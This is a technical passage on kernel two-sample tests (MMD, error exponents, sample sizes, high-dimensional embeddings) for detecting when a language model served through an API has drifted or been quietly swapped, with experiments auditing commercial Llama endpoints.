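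A permutation threshold removes this problem only if the kernel ignores ordinary variation. If the kernel records only whether an answer shows the new behaviour, all the old answers look identical, and the test needs six occurrences, or about 1,310 outputs. It needs six rather than five because the MMD treats an increase and a decrease alike. A general text kernel also registers ordinary differences between answers, which keep the threshold high. If the kernel measures these differences as being as large as those among the normal scores above, the 5% threshold is about 1.33/√n, which falls to 0.01 at about 18,000 outputs per side. This is far below 615,000, but the required sample size still grows as 1/ε².

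### Why the exponent takes over so slowly

For the normal shift we can see exactly what the rule leaves out. When β is small, the best test has

−ln β ≈ δ²n/4 − z_α δ√(n/2) + z_α²/2 + ln[√(2π)(δ√(n/2) − z_α)].

The rule uses only the first term, 2nD*. The second term depends on the level α and grows with the square root of n, so it becomes negligible relative to the first only in very large samples. With 127 outputs per side and α = 0.05, the first term is 7.9 and the second subtracts 6.6, nearly as much. The other terms add about 3.1, which brings the total to about 4.5, close to the 4.6 that corresponds to β = 0.01.

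In January 2026, Harsha and colleagues published the approximation −(1/n) ln β ≈ 2D* − √(V/n)√q. It has a square-root term of the same kind, in which q depends on both the level and the number of outcomes.

For the rise in refusals from 10% to 20%, this formula is less accurate than the simple rule. V is about 0.040, so at a level of 0.05 the formula gives about 770 outputs per side. The simple rule gives 228, and a chi-squared test actually needs about 460. The formula overshoots because it leaves out the terms that added back 3.1 in the normal case, which are still large at this sample size.

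The dependence on the number of outcomes is more useful. Suppose the monitor also sorts the non-refusal answers into 99 equally common topics, and the update does not change the topics' relative frequencies. The sorting carries no information about the change, so D* and V stay the same and the rule still gives 228. But the test now has to allow for chance differences among 100 categories, so a chi-squared test needs about 1,800 outputs per side, four times as many as before. The formula gives 12,600. Harsha and colleagues consider it challenging to extend the result beyond finite sets of outputs, because q has no upper limit as the number of outcomes grows.

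For the MMD, the square-root term is an open problem even with finitely many outcomes, because the correct threshold depends on the unknown P, which makes the probability of missing a change much harder to bound. The term need not put kernels at a disadvantage. In the related problem where P is known, Harsha and colleagues had already shown that a divergence outside the Kullback–Leibler family can have a smaller square-root penalty for some changes.

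Another result from the same month shows why α can have no effect in the limit. *Asymptotically Optimal Tests for One- and Two-Sample Problems* (Grootveld, Chen and Gandikota, 2026) proves that if a test's β falls faster than the optimal rate for some pair P and Q, its false alarm rate approaches 1 exponentially fast when both samples come from the compromise distribution R*. Even a monitor allowed a 99% false alarm rate could not achieve a better exponent. It would benefit only through factors that the exponent omits, as the column for α = 0.5 illustrates.

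The test by Grootveld and colleagues shows how little an optimal exponent can guarantee. It reports drift when the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two empirical distributions exceeds a threshold that shrinks to zero as the samples grow. This divergence is infinite whenever the reference sample contains an output that is missing from the live one. With long answers that never repeat, the test would therefore always report drift, whereas a permutation test with the exact-match kernel never would. Both tests have the optimal exponent on a finite set of possible answers, because every possible answer appears many times in the limit of large samples. Grootveld and colleagues guarantee the level of their test only in that limit.

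### Kernel choice at ordinary sample sizes

The exponent also does not depend on the kernel. In a remark on their theorem, Zhu and colleagues explain that this does not contradict earlier studies in which the choice of kernel mattered, because the sub-exponential term can dominate in finite samples. Setting data aside to choose a kernel leaves fewer observations for the test, so they suggest that with a large enough sample it may be better to test on all the data, provided the kernel is "not too poor".

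Zhu and colleagues ran an experiment on the Blobs data to illustrate this trade-off. The data has nine clusters on a three-by-three grid, with centres 10 units apart. In P, each cluster is a round normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and in Q, the two coordinates have a correlation of 5/7, which stretches every cluster along a diagonal. Each sample had 720 points, and choosing the bandwidth from part of the data left 540 or 360 for the test. They ran 200 trials at a level of 0.1 and plotted β against the bandwidth for all three sample sizes.

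The chosen bandwidths came close to the best ones, though many others did at least as well on all 720 points. The bandwidth mattered less as the sample grew, which Zhu and colleagues interpret as the exponential term starting to dominate.

That reading is hard to reconcile with the size of the exponent. For these two distributions D* is about 0.110 nats, so the rule gives 21 points per side for β = 0.01, and at 360 points it predicts a β of about 3 × 10⁻³⁵. Yet differences between bandwidths showed up in 200 trials, which are too few to reliably detect a β below 0.005. The choice of kernel therefore still mattered at 17 times the sample size the rule gives, even with two-dimensional data.

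Someone who knew about the clusters could detect the difference at the same level with a little over 40 points per side, by subtracting the nearest centre from every point and comparing the correlations of what remains. The kernel test doesn't use that knowledge. It needs a bandwidth near 1 to register the shape of a cluster, but then only pairs within the same cluster, one in nine, have a score much above zero. The squared MMD is at most about 0.003 with such a bandwidth. The distribution-free threshold would fall to the corresponding MMD at about 18,500 points per side, so the detections in the experiment must have relied on the permutation threshold. With the median heuristic, the bandwidth would be about 14, the typical distance between points in different clusters, and the clusters' shapes would barely affect the scores.

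### When both distributions are known

In some problems, an exponent does predict sample sizes fairly well. In the simplest, an auditor knows both P and Q exactly and only has to decide which of them produced a sample. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing*, observe that if P and Q are equally likely beforehand, the sample size the exponent suggests is correct up to a constant factor.

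*The Sample Complexity of Distributed Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing under Information Constraints* (2025) gives explicit constants. For equal prior probabilities and a small average error e, the required number of outputs lies, apart from rounding, between

ln(1/2e) / (4D*) and ln(1/2e) / D*,

where D* is the exponent for equal samples used above. For the normal shift with e = 0.01, these limits are 32 and 126, and the best test needs 87.

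Pensia and colleagues also show how easily the agreement breaks down when one hypothesis is much more likely than the other. In their example, which is close to the second case above, a behaviour never occurs under one hypothesis and occurs with a small probability ε under the other. Suppose ε = 0.01 and there is one chance in a million that the model has changed. Always answering "no change" is then wrong one time in a million, and the auditor wants to cut this error to one in ten million. She needs only a 90% chance of seeing the behaviour if the model has changed, which takes 230 outputs, while the exponent gives an estimate of about 1,600. If there is instead one chance in a million that the model has not changed, she does need about 1,600, because she must almost never mistake a changed model for an unchanged one.

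The exponent is the same in both situations because prior probabilities have no effect on it in the limit. Pensia and colleagues replace it with a sample-size formula that accounts for the prior and the target error and is correct up to constant factors. They extend the formula to tests with separate limits on false alarms and misses, where the sample size depends on both limits. Using the formula still requires knowing P and Q.

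Espinosa, Silva and Piantanida (2021) take a more favourable view of exponents in *On the Exponential Approximation of Type II Error Probability of Distributed Test of Independence*. They study a detector that must decide whether the readings of two sensors are related when one sensor can send only compressed data. They compute bounds on β for finite samples and conclude that the exponential approximation is a valuable proxy for the real error probability.

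Espinosa and colleagues assume finitely many possible readings and distributions that the designer knows, so their result is weak evidence about a kernel test on text. They also measure the gap between −(1/n) ln β and its limit, and a moderate gap can mean a large error in β. With 603 outputs per side and a level of 0.05, the best test for the normal shift has reached 73% of its limiting exponent. Its β is 10⁻¹², while the exponential approximation gives about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷. The discrepancy in sample size is milder, since reaching a β of 10⁻¹² takes 603 outputs per side and the approximation predicts 443.

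### Changes that nobody can specify in advance

D* depends on both P and Q, which someone monitoring an endpoint does not have. Q does not exist until the change happens, and by then the sample size has already been chosen. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that D* may be hard to compute and suggest using its upper bound, (1 − c)D(P‖Q). The bound may be adequate for comparing problems of similar difficulty, but it understates the sample size when planning a test, because a larger exponent gives a smaller sample. In the refusal example, it would reduce the rule's sample size from 228 to 126.

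The rule also fails for very large changes. If D* is above 2.3 nats, the rule gives a sample size of one output per side for β = 0.01, but a permutation test at a level of 0.05 cannot raise an alarm with fewer than four per side.

Nor can a monitor escape by choosing one generous sample size for all possible changes. Suppose an update alters a share ε of answers. With probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, none of the n live answers is altered, and the test then behaves as if the model had not changed. Its power is therefore at most

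α + 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ.

With 10,000 live outputs and a change in one answer per million, the chance of detection is at most one percentage point above the false alarm rate. For any sample size n, every test of level α is nearly useless if the fraction of changed answers, ε, is small enough. This limit is why Zhu and colleagues turned to large samples.

In that example D* is tiny too, so the rule would at least give a sample size in the millions. For other changes, the rule does not show that a large sample is needed. For example, a model might spread its probability evenly over 10¹⁰⁰ possible answers to a prompt. To save money, the provider draws a million answers from it and then replies only with one of these, chosen at random. Almost every previously possible answer now has probability zero, so D* is very large, about 108 nats, and the rule gives a sample size of less than one output.

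But anyone who has not seen the provider's list cannot tell a live sample with no repeated answers from a sample from the old model. The chance of a repeat among 100 live answers is about 0.5%, so the power of any test at a level of 0.05, averaged over the lists the provider might have drawn, is at most about 5.5%. An even chance of one repeat requires about 1,180 live answers. If the list has a trillion answers, D* is still 101 nats, but an even chance of a repeat requires about 1.2 million live answers. So no fixed multiple of the rule is a safe sample size for every change.

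## Does kernel-independence survive high-dimensional text embeddings?

Kernel-independence holds in theory for embeddings of any fixed length, since every bounded, continuous and characteristic kernel reaches the exponent D* as the samples grow. But it is not a guide to the test's behaviour at practical sample sizes. Text embeddings often have several hundred coordinates, and embeddings with more coordinates require more outputs before D* describes how the test behaves.

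### The theorem applied to embeddings

The theorem's conditions do not depend on the number of coordinates. Zhu and colleagues prove their extension of Sanov's theorem for any Polish space, a class that includes the space of vectors of any given length.

An encoder can lower D* only by giving different answers the same vector. If it never does so, D* is the same for the vectors as for the texts, even if the old and new answers get vectors that differ only in the eighth decimal place. A kernel test would detect that difference as the sample size goes to infinity, but at any realistic sample size the kernel would score such vectors as identical.

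If the encoder does merge answers, D* can fall. Suppose an update adds a corrupted ending, which the old model never produced, to 1% of answers. In half of these answers, the ending lies beyond the encoder's length limit, so only 0.5% of the vectors show the change. D* drops from about 0.0050 to 0.0025, and the rule from the previous section gives about 919 outputs per side instead of 458. If every corrupted ending lies beyond the limit, the old and new vectors have the same distribution and D* is zero. Song proves that any test of level α on such vectors has power of at most α, whatever the kernel and sample size.

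The linear and cosine kernels are not characteristic, so the theorem does not cover them. When a change leaves the average vector the same, a test with the linear kernel has an exponent of zero even though D* is positive. When the average changes, these kernels can perform as well as any other.

The theorem also gives no rate when the old and new vectors never coincide, because D* is then infinite. Kernel tests can still miss such a change with samples of ordinary size, as they did in both of the experiments below where D* is infinite.

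Even when D* is finite, the theorem holds the dimension fixed while the sample size grows. For each dimension, the exponent dominates beyond some sample size, but the theorem does not bound how fast that size rises with the dimension.

### A small shift among 768 coordinates

In one dimension, raising the mean of a normally distributed score by half a standard deviation gave D* = 1/32, and the rule gave a sample size of 74 outputs per side. Suppose instead that each output is a vector of d = 768 coordinates, a common length for text embeddings. The coordinates are independent and normal with variance 1, and the update raises the mean of the first coordinate by δ = 0.5. The other 767 have the same distribution before and after the update, so they add nothing to D*, which is still 1/32, and the rule still gives 74 outputs per side.

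Take the kernel k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/(4d)), which for d = 1 is the one used in the earlier calculation. Many papers write the Gaussian kernel as exp(−‖x − y‖²/(2γ²)). In that notation its squared bandwidth γ² is 2d, or 1,536, which is also the average squared distance between two old outputs. A formula from Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014), in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, gives

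MMD² = 2 (1 + 1/d)^(−d/2) [1 − exp(−δ² / (4(d + 1)))].

For d = 768, the part before the square brackets is about 1.213 and the part inside them about 0.0000813. The squared MMD is therefore about 0.0000986, and the MMD about 0.0099, compared with 0.209 in one dimension. The distribution-free threshold of 7.84/√n falls to 0.0099 at about 623,000 outputs per side. (If λ in the formula exp(−‖x − y‖²/λ²) is the median distance, the kernel is slightly narrower and the figure is about 514,000.)

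A permutation threshold does much better. The squared distance between two outputs averages 1,536 with a standard deviation of only 78, and over so narrow a range the kernel is almost a straight line in the squared distance. The estimated squared MMD is then nearly proportional to an estimate U of the squared distance between the old and new average vectors. U averages 0 if nothing has changed and δ² = 0.25 if the mean has shifted. Ramdas, Reddi and colleagues (2015), in *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs*, give its standard deviation in large samples:

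√(8d) / n without a change, and √(8d/n² + 8δ²/n) with one.

With 1,400 outputs per side, U has a standard deviation of 0.056 when there is no shift, so the 5% threshold is about 1.645 × 0.056 = 0.092. After the shift, U averages 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.068. The threshold is 2.3 standard deviations below that average, so the test misses the shift about 1% of the time. With the 74 outputs per side that the rule gives, the threshold is about 1.74, seven times the squared shift, and the test detects the shift only about 8% of the time.

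The next table repeats the calculation for other dimensions, with a level of 0.05 and β = 0.01. The last column gives the sample size at which the distribution-free threshold falls to the true MMD.

| Coordinates | Rule | Permutation threshold | Distribution-free threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74 | 170 | 1,410 |
| 100 | 74 | 600 | 82,000 |
| 768 | 74 | 1,400 | 623,000 |
| 3,072 | 74 | 2,600 | 2,490,000 |

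In high dimensions, the required sample size grows roughly with the square root of the dimension for the permutation threshold and in proportion to the dimension for the distribution-free threshold. Each unchanged coordinate adds chance variation to U without adding to the signal.

The exponent does eventually determine the required sample size. For a test that compares the two average vectors, the ratio of the required sample size to the rule's prediction falls to two at about 40,000 outputs per side, where β is around 10⁻⁵⁴⁵.

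This failure isn't specific to kernel tests. Ramdas and colleagues prove that when the coordinates are uncorrelated and equally variable, no test can beat the power formula behind the 1,400 if it has to detect a shift of this length in any direction. Someone who knew that only the first coordinate could rise would need 127 outputs per side. The other 1,270 or so are needed because the direction is unknown, and D* doesn't account for them.

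### Fair alternatives

A change in a single coordinate out of 768 may be an unreasonably hard case. How well kernel tests work in high dimensions depends heavily on how the change grows with the dimension, and Reddi and colleagues found that earlier researchers had rarely justified how they scaled it in their experiments. Moving the mean from 0 to 1 in one coordinate keeps the Kullback–Leibler divergence at half a nat whatever the dimension, whereas moving it to 1 in all d coordinates raises the divergence to d/2 nats, so the problem gets easier as the dimension rises. Gretton and colleagues had moved the mean in every coordinate in one experiment and found that power fell only slowly.

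Reddi and colleagues propose holding the divergence constant when comparing dimensions, and they call changes that meet this condition fair alternatives. The 768-coordinate example is one. When only the mean of a normal distribution shifts and the two samples are the same size, D* is a quarter of the divergence, so it stays constant too.

They ran permutation tests on three fair alternatives: a mean shift between normal distributions, a mean shift between Laplace distributions (which have heavier tails), and a fourfold difference in the variance of one coordinate. Power fell as the dimension rose for every bandwidth they tried. The median heuristic worked best for the normal shift, but much larger bandwidths did better for the Laplace shift with a Laplace kernel.

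Under fair alternatives, the MMD shrinks as the dimension rises, so it becomes harder to distinguish from zero with an equally accurate estimate. The belief that kernel tests escape this problem came partly from the fact that, as the sample grows, the error of the estimated MMD shrinks at the same rate in every dimension.

For the normal mean shift, the squared MMD falls in proportion to 1/d at best, and exponentially in d if the bandwidth is too small. Keeping the one-dimensional kernel exp(−‖x − y‖²/4) in the 768-coordinate example would give a squared MMD of about 10⁻¹¹⁷.

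Reddi and colleagues attribute the loss of power to the shrinking MMD, but say that this doesn't settle the matter. With a permutation threshold, it is only part of the explanation, because the chance variation of the estimate shrinks too. Between one dimension and 768, the squared MMD in the example falls by a factor of about 440, while the sample size for the permutation test rises by a factor of about eight. The distribution-free threshold doesn't shrink with dimension, because it depends on the kernel's largest possible score, which stays at 1.

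### Mean shifts and the bandwidth

A finite-sample form of kernel-independence holds for mean shifts. Ramdas and colleagues let the sample size and the dimension grow together and prove that the power of the Gaussian-kernel test does not depend on the bandwidth, provided the bandwidth is large enough compared with the median distance. The test has the same power as the energy distance test and the linear-kernel MMD test, which is designed only to compare means. The Gaussian kernel and the energy distance can also detect changes that leave the mean alone, and Ramdas and colleagues conclude that this generality loses no power against mean shifts.

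The near-straight line noted above explains this. When all distances are about equal, a Gaussian kernel with a wide bandwidth ranks pairs almost exactly as a linear kernel would. Changing the bandwidth only changes the slope of the line, and the slope multiplies the real estimate and every shuffled one by the same number.

The proof covers only bandwidths that grow faster than the median distance, which excludes the median heuristic. Ramdas and colleagues conjecture that the result extends to the median heuristic, and their simulations support this. For the independent normal coordinates above, calculating the variance of the estimate directly at the median-heuristic bandwidth gives the same 1,400.

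How much the kernel affects the required sample size depends on which threshold the test uses. With a bandwidth ten times wider in the 768-coordinate example, the permutation test still needs about 1,400 outputs per side, but the distribution-free test needs about 38 million instead of 623,000. Zhu and colleagues proved that the kernel has no effect on the distribution-free test in the limit, but at practical sample sizes that test depends on the kernel more than the permutation test does.

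It also depends on comparing every output with every other. Ramdas, Reddi and colleagues (2014), in *On the High-dimensional Power of Linear-time Kernel Two-Sample Testing*, derived a similar power formula for the linear-time estimate, which makes far fewer comparisons. Its power also doesn't depend on the bandwidth once the bandwidth is wide enough. But the linear-time test needs about 1.55 million outputs per side, by that formula, to detect the shift among 768 coordinates, over a thousand times as many as the full estimate needs.

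### Changes that leave the mean in place

A drifting model may change the variety of its answers, or which features occur together, without moving the average embedding. Which of these changes a kernel test can detect depends on how the sample size compares with the dimension. In *Kernel Two-Sample Tests in High Dimension*, Yan and Zhang (2022) work this out for kernels that depend only on the Euclidean distance between vectors, letting both the total number of outputs, N, and the number of coordinates, p, grow.

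They expand the kernel around the typical squared distance. The leading terms respond to differences in the mean and in the total variance (the sum of the variances of all the coordinates). The next term responds to differences in the covariances, and later ones to differences in higher moments, such as skewness. In high dimensions the squared distances vary little relative to their average, so each further term is smaller than the last, and a test needs more outputs to distinguish it from noise.

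| If N grows more slowly than | the test has no useful power when the distributions share | Value of the bound at p = 768 |
|---|---|---|
| p^(1/2) | the mean and the total variance | 28 |
| p^(3/2) | the mean and all covariances | 21,300 |
| p^(7/2) | the first four moments | 12.6 billion |

The last column, including the figure of 21,300 outputs, gives only a sense of scale, because Yan and Zhang prove rates of growth with unspecified constants. Their results also assume that each vector is a linear combination of independent variables, and the results for higher moments limit how large the differences may be. Still, although a Gaussian kernel is characteristic in every dimension, with a modest sample of long vectors it detects little beyond differences in means and covariances.

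One of their simulations shows how little D* has to do with this. It compared vectors of 50 independent coordinates, all normal with mean 1 and variance 1 in one distribution and all Poisson with the same mean and variance in the other. The two distributions differ in their third moments, but when the sample was small compared with p^(3/2), about 350, the test raised an alarm hardly more often than its false alarm rate. Yet a Poisson count is always a whole number and a normal variable almost never is, so the distributions do not overlap, D* is infinite, and a single vector is enough to tell them apart.

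The choice of kernel matters for detecting covariance changes, even when the threshold is calibrated to the kernel. Yan and Zhang simulated 800 normal coordinates that were independent in P. In Q, the correlation was 0.5 between neighbouring coordinates and halved with each further place apart. In their formula for samples that are small relative to the dimension, the ratio of the signal to its chance variation is proportional to a constant that depends on the kernel. When squared distances are divided by the number of coordinates, this constant is 1 for the Gaussian kernel, 0.6 for a Laplace kernel based on ordinary distance, 0.5 for the rational quadratic kernel, and 0.25 for the energy distance. The power in their simulations followed the same order.

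By this formula, a test at level 0.05 with the Gaussian kernel needs about 510 outputs per side to miss the change only 1% of the time. The energy distance would need roughly four times as many. D* for this change is about 30 nats because hundreds of small correlations add up, so the rule gives a sample size of less than one output.

The bandwidth can also affect power. The power of the Gaussian test rose as Yan and Zhang lowered the squared bandwidth from 2p to p/2, and their formula implies that halving the squared bandwidth halves the number of outputs needed. For a mean shift, however, they find, as Ramdas and colleagues did, that neither the kernel nor the bandwidth affects power. No single bandwidth therefore suits every kind of drift. When the kind of drift is unknown, there is some reason to set the bandwidth below the median heuristic, though not so far below that every pair of outputs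 looks unrelated.

### The checkerboard

The most extreme case comes from distributional reinforcement learning, in which a program learns the whole distribution of its future rewards instead of only the average. In *Bellman Contraction under MMD*, Debes and Tuytelaars (2026) study which kernels suit that task and measure how well each one separates two samples. They place points on the corners of a d-dimensional cube, where each coordinate is either positive or negative. P is uniform over the corners with an even number of negative coordinates, and Q is uniform over those with an odd number. In two dimensions this looks like a checkerboard.

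They drew 100 points from each distribution and ran a permutation test at level 0.05, repeating this 1,000 times for each setting. They used 50 kernels of the form −‖x − y‖^α, with α between 0.2 and 2. At α = 2 the kernel compares only means, which are equal here. As the dimension rose, the tests with larger α lost power first, and by dimension 16 the test did not detect the difference with any kernel they tried. But for a mean shift, power did not depend on α in any dimension up to 64.

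P and Q never share a corner, so D* is infinite in every dimension. The change is still hard to detect because any 15 of the 16 coordinates have the same joint distribution under P and Q, and the difference is visible only in all 16 together. The exact-match kernel would do no better, because each distribution has 32,768 corners in 16 dimensions and a sample of 100 contains a repeated corner only about 14% of the time.

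Debes and Tuytelaars tried only one family of kernels, and another kernel makes the problem easy. Let s(x) be 1 if x has an even number of negative coordinates and −1 if it has an odd number. Adding s(x)s(y) to a Gaussian kernel gives another characteristic kernel on the corners, and a permutation test with it would detect the change with four points in each sample. Someone would have to suspect the pattern to choose this kernel, but the example shows that the sample size needed can depend heavily on the kernel, even though the choice of kernel does not affect a finite exponent.

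### Correlated coordinates and effective dimension

Real embeddings do not have independent coordinates of equal variance. For a mean shift, the power formula of Ramdas and colleagues also covers correlated coordinates. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the embeddings, and Tr(Σ²) the sum of its squared entries. When the mean does not shift, the standard deviation of U becomes √(8 Tr(Σ²))/n. When it does, the term 8δ²/n becomes 8δᵀΣδ/n, where δ is now the vector by which the mean shifts.

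Suppose the mean moves by half a standard deviation along one principal direction of the embeddings, in which their variance is v. Dividing U by v gives the earlier calculation again, with d replaced by an effective dimension of

Tr(Σ²) / v².

D* is still 1/32, because it measures the shift against the spread in that direction alone. The effective dimension can be far below or far above the number of coordinates. For example, if 768 coordinates have a total variance of 768, with a variance of 10 in each of 50 principal directions and about 0.37 in each of the other 718, then Tr(Σ²) is about 5,100.

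| Direction of the shift | Effective dimension | Permutation threshold | Distribution-free threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the 50 with high variance | 51 | 480 | 63,000 |
| One of the 718 with low variance | 36,600 | 8,700 | 1,670,000 |

Correlation therefore helps only if drift shows up in the directions in which ordinary answers vary most. If an update changes something the old model kept nearly constant, such as tone, variation in other directions can hide the change.

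One remedy is to rescale every direction to the same variance, which would make the effective dimension 768 for every shift. Hotelling's test does this with the covariance matrix estimated from the samples. But as Ramdas and colleagues recount, its power falls to the level α as the dimension approaches the sample size, and beyond that point the test is undefined because the estimated matrix has no inverse. A large stored reference sample would give a better estimate of the matrix.

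Matching outputs by prompt also raises the effective dimension. With K equally likely prompts, the test estimates K separate differences between averages, each from 1/K of the outputs. If the embeddings spread equally around each prompt's average and every average shifts by the same amount, the effective dimension is K times as large, although D* does not change. For 25 prompts and 768 independent coordinates, the permutation test needs about 6,400 outputs per side in total, or 255 per prompt. Comparing only the two overall averages, with equal numbers of outputs per prompt and labels shuffled within each prompt, would bring the total back to about 1,400 but would miss shifts that cancel between prompts.

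### Low intrinsic dimension

Embeddings may also have fewer degrees of freedom than coordinates. The intrinsic dimension of a set of points is the number of coordinates needed to describe them when the axes can curve, so a bent wire has an intrinsic dimension of one. If answers to a prompt vary in only a few ways, their embeddings should lie close to a surface of low intrinsic dimension.

*Kernel Two-Sample Tests for Manifold Data* (2021) proves that a kernel test can benefit from this. For points that lie exactly on a smooth surface of intrinsic dimension r, the test is powerful once n exceeds a constant times

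Δ^(−2 − r/(2s)),

where Δ is the squared difference between the two densities, added up over the surface, and s measures how smooth the densities are. The number of coordinates does not appear in the exponent. With Δ = 0.1 and s = 1, the expression is 10⁷ for r = 10, while for r = 768 it would be 10³⁸⁶. Even the first figure is large because the guarantee covers every pair of densities of that smoothness, including pairs that differ only in fine detail. A plain shift in the mean can take far fewer outputs.

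The guarantee also needs a suitable bandwidth. *A Manifold Two-Sample Test Study* (2022) stresses this condition and describes kernel tests for such data as sensitive to the choice of kernel. So even where low intrinsic dimension makes the test workable, its performance still depends on the kernel.

The intrinsic dimension of real embeddings depends partly on how one uses the encoder. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) studies encoders that take an instruction along with the text, to explain why some tasks tolerate having fewer dimensions better than others. For each instruction, it estimates the intrinsic dimension by comparing each point's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, and measures isotropy, or how evenly the embeddings spread over all directions. These measurements describe collections of different texts.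 Drift monitoring would require the same measurements for repeated answers to one prompt, which probably vary in fewer ways.

A low intrinsic dimension would not settle the sample size by itself, because a simple surface can wind through every coordinate. Let t be an angle drawn uniformly from a full circle, and let the embedding be

(cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t, …, cos 384t, sin 384t).

These points lie on a closed curve, so their intrinsic dimension is one. Yet their 768 coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variances, so the effective dimension for a mean shift is 768. If an update makes some angles more common, raising the mean of the first coordinate by half a standard deviation and leaving the other means unchanged, a test with the linear kernel again needs roughly 1,400 outputs per side. A monitor that recorded only cos t would need about a tenth as many.

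## What have experiments on real language models shown about sample size and kernel choice?

Gao and colleagues made the fullest comparison of kernels on language model outputs. They used 25 prompts, each asking a model to continue a 100-character snippet of Wikipedia in one of five languages, and compared five open models at full precision (32-bit numbers) with altered versions. Some versions stored the weights in 16, 8 or 4 bits. Others added a watermark, which biases the choice of tokens so that software can later recognise the text. Outputs were at most 50 tokens long. With an average of ten outputs per prompt on each side of the comparison (250 per side) and a significance level of 0.05, the Hamming kernel reached a median power of 77.4%.

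The exact-match kernel did far worse on the same task. The table shows the power of both kernels for Llama 3 8B on the Wikipedia prompts and on 20 programming tasks.

| Prompts | Alteration | Hamming kernel | Exact-match kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Watermark | 100% | 4% |
| Wikipedia | 4-bit weights | 93% | 5% |
| Wikipedia | 8-bit weights | 79% | 4% |
| Programming | Watermark | 99% | 46% |
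| Programming | 4-bit weights | 100% | 77% |
| Programming | 8-bit weights | 32% | 16% |

On Wikipedia text, the exact-match test raised an alarm no more often than chance, because two continuations of an article are almost never identical. This happened even though the exact-match kernel, unlike the Hamming kernel, can distinguish any two distributions. The test did better on programming, probably because a model often writes the same short function in the same way.

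Gao and colleagues also tried a kernel based on edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one answer into another. Its power for Llama 3 8B was only 14% to 16%, even though edit distance handles extra words better than the Hamming kernel does. An extra word adds only one edit, but it misaligns everything after it in the Hamming comparison. The likely cause of the low power is the bandwidth. The kernel is exp(−distance), so two answers 30 edits apart score about 10⁻¹³, and the kernel hardly differs from exact match.

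The choice of prompts mattered as much as the choice of kernel. With the Hamming kernel, the test detected the 8-bit version of Llama 3 8B every time on French or Spanish snippets, but only 11% of the time on English ones. Gao and colleagues found no pattern of open-ended tasks being harder to test than constrained ones, though they had expected one.

The kernel ranking seemed to reverse for 16-bit weights. The Hamming kernel had little power against this change at 250 outputs per side, and its power rose slowly up to 2,500, while other tests reached full power. Gao and colleagues conclude that the two precisions differ in ways the Hamming kernel hardly captures. This would fit the theory, since a characteristic kernel must eventually overtake one that misses part of the change.

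But the design of the simulation may explain the reversal. It drew outputs with replacement from a stored collection of 15,000 full-precision outputs per prompt and 5,000 from each altered version, so it sometimes picked the same stored output twice. At 100 outputs per prompt, this would create about 25 pairs of identical outputs in the altered sample and about eight in the reference sample. It could not create matches between the two samples, because they came from separate collections. If long answers never repeated otherwise, the excess of matches within samples over matches between them would be nearly six times the chance variation between two full-precision samples. The exact-match test would then raise an alarm almost every time, even if the two precisions behaved identically. At ten outputs per prompt, the expected number of these repeats is about a third, so the problem does not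 affect the table above.

### Longer outputs

At a fixed sample size, longer outputs can make a change harder to detect, even though the exponent D* cannot fall with length, since a 50-token output contains its own first five tokens. Gao and colleagues used 250 outputs per side and varied the length from one token to 50. The exact-match test and two classical tests that count identical outputs gained a little power between one token and five, then lost most of their power as the outputs grew longer. The Hamming and all-substrings kernels kept much more of their power because they also count partial matches.

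Most APIs return text rather than tokens, so the researchers also ran the Hamming test on characters, using up to about 1,000 per answer. For Llama 3 8B, this greatly reduced the test's power.

| Alteration | Tokens, 10 outputs per prompt | Characters, 10 per prompt | Characters, 50 per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | 100% | 62% | 100% |
| 4-bit weights | 93% | 38% | 100% |
| 8-bit weights | 79% | 30% | 96% |

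The answers carry almost the same information in either form, so D* barely changes. But the kernel now compares different units, so one extra letter misaligns the rest of the answer. Using five times as many outputs more than made up for the loss.

### Small changes and partial changes

Power varied widely around the median of 77.4%. Against 8-bit weights, the token-level Hamming test had full power for both 70-billion-parameter Llama models, but only 30% for Mistral 7B, 8% for Llama 3.1 8B and 6% for Gemma 2 9B. The last two figures are about what chance would give.

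In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) got less encouraging results with the same kernel and the same kind of prompts. For smaller quantized models, the test's power was below 0.2 and usually close to 0.05. They also simulated a provider that reroutes only some requests, by mixing outputs from 8-bit versions of two 70-billion-parameter models into outputs from the originals. When the 8-bit share fell to 20%, the power dropped to about the test's significance level.

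The drop fits the earlier calculation that the sample a general text kernel needs grows as 1/ε² when only a share ε of outputs changes. If a test needs 250 outputs per side to detect a full replacement, it would need about 6,250 per side when 20% of outputs change, and about 9,800 when 16% change, the share that Anthropic's misrouting bug reached in its worst hour.

Other kinds of change are much easier to detect. Even when comparing outputs character by character, with 250 outputs per side, Gao and colleagues detected every replacement of one model by another from a different family. The test's power was about 76% when Llama 3.1 8B replaced its predecessor, Llama 3 8B, and at least 97% when the temperature changed from 1 to 0.5 or 1.5.

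They also kept the live sample at 250 outputs and enlarged the reference sample from 250 to 10,000. In theory, a very large reference sample nearly doubles the exponent per live output when the change is small. But measured power rose only slightly for most of the tests, so the exponent did not predict well how much the extra reference outputs would help.

In the summer of 2024 the researchers tested 31 commercial endpoints through which nine companies served four Llama models. Each audit cost less than a dollar. They counted an endpoint as different only if its outputs differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions of Meta's published weights, and only if the test rejected in at least half of ten repeated samples. Eleven endpoints counted as different: four at Amazon, four at Perplexity, two at Groq and one at Fireworks. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the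 published weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

A pass was much weaker evidence than a failure. Under the same decision rule, the test never flagged an 8-bit Llama 3 8B that the researchers ran themselves, and it flagged an 8-bit Llama 3.1 8B only 12% of the time. Several of the 20 endpoints that passed could therefore have been running 8-bit versions.

### False alarms from serving software

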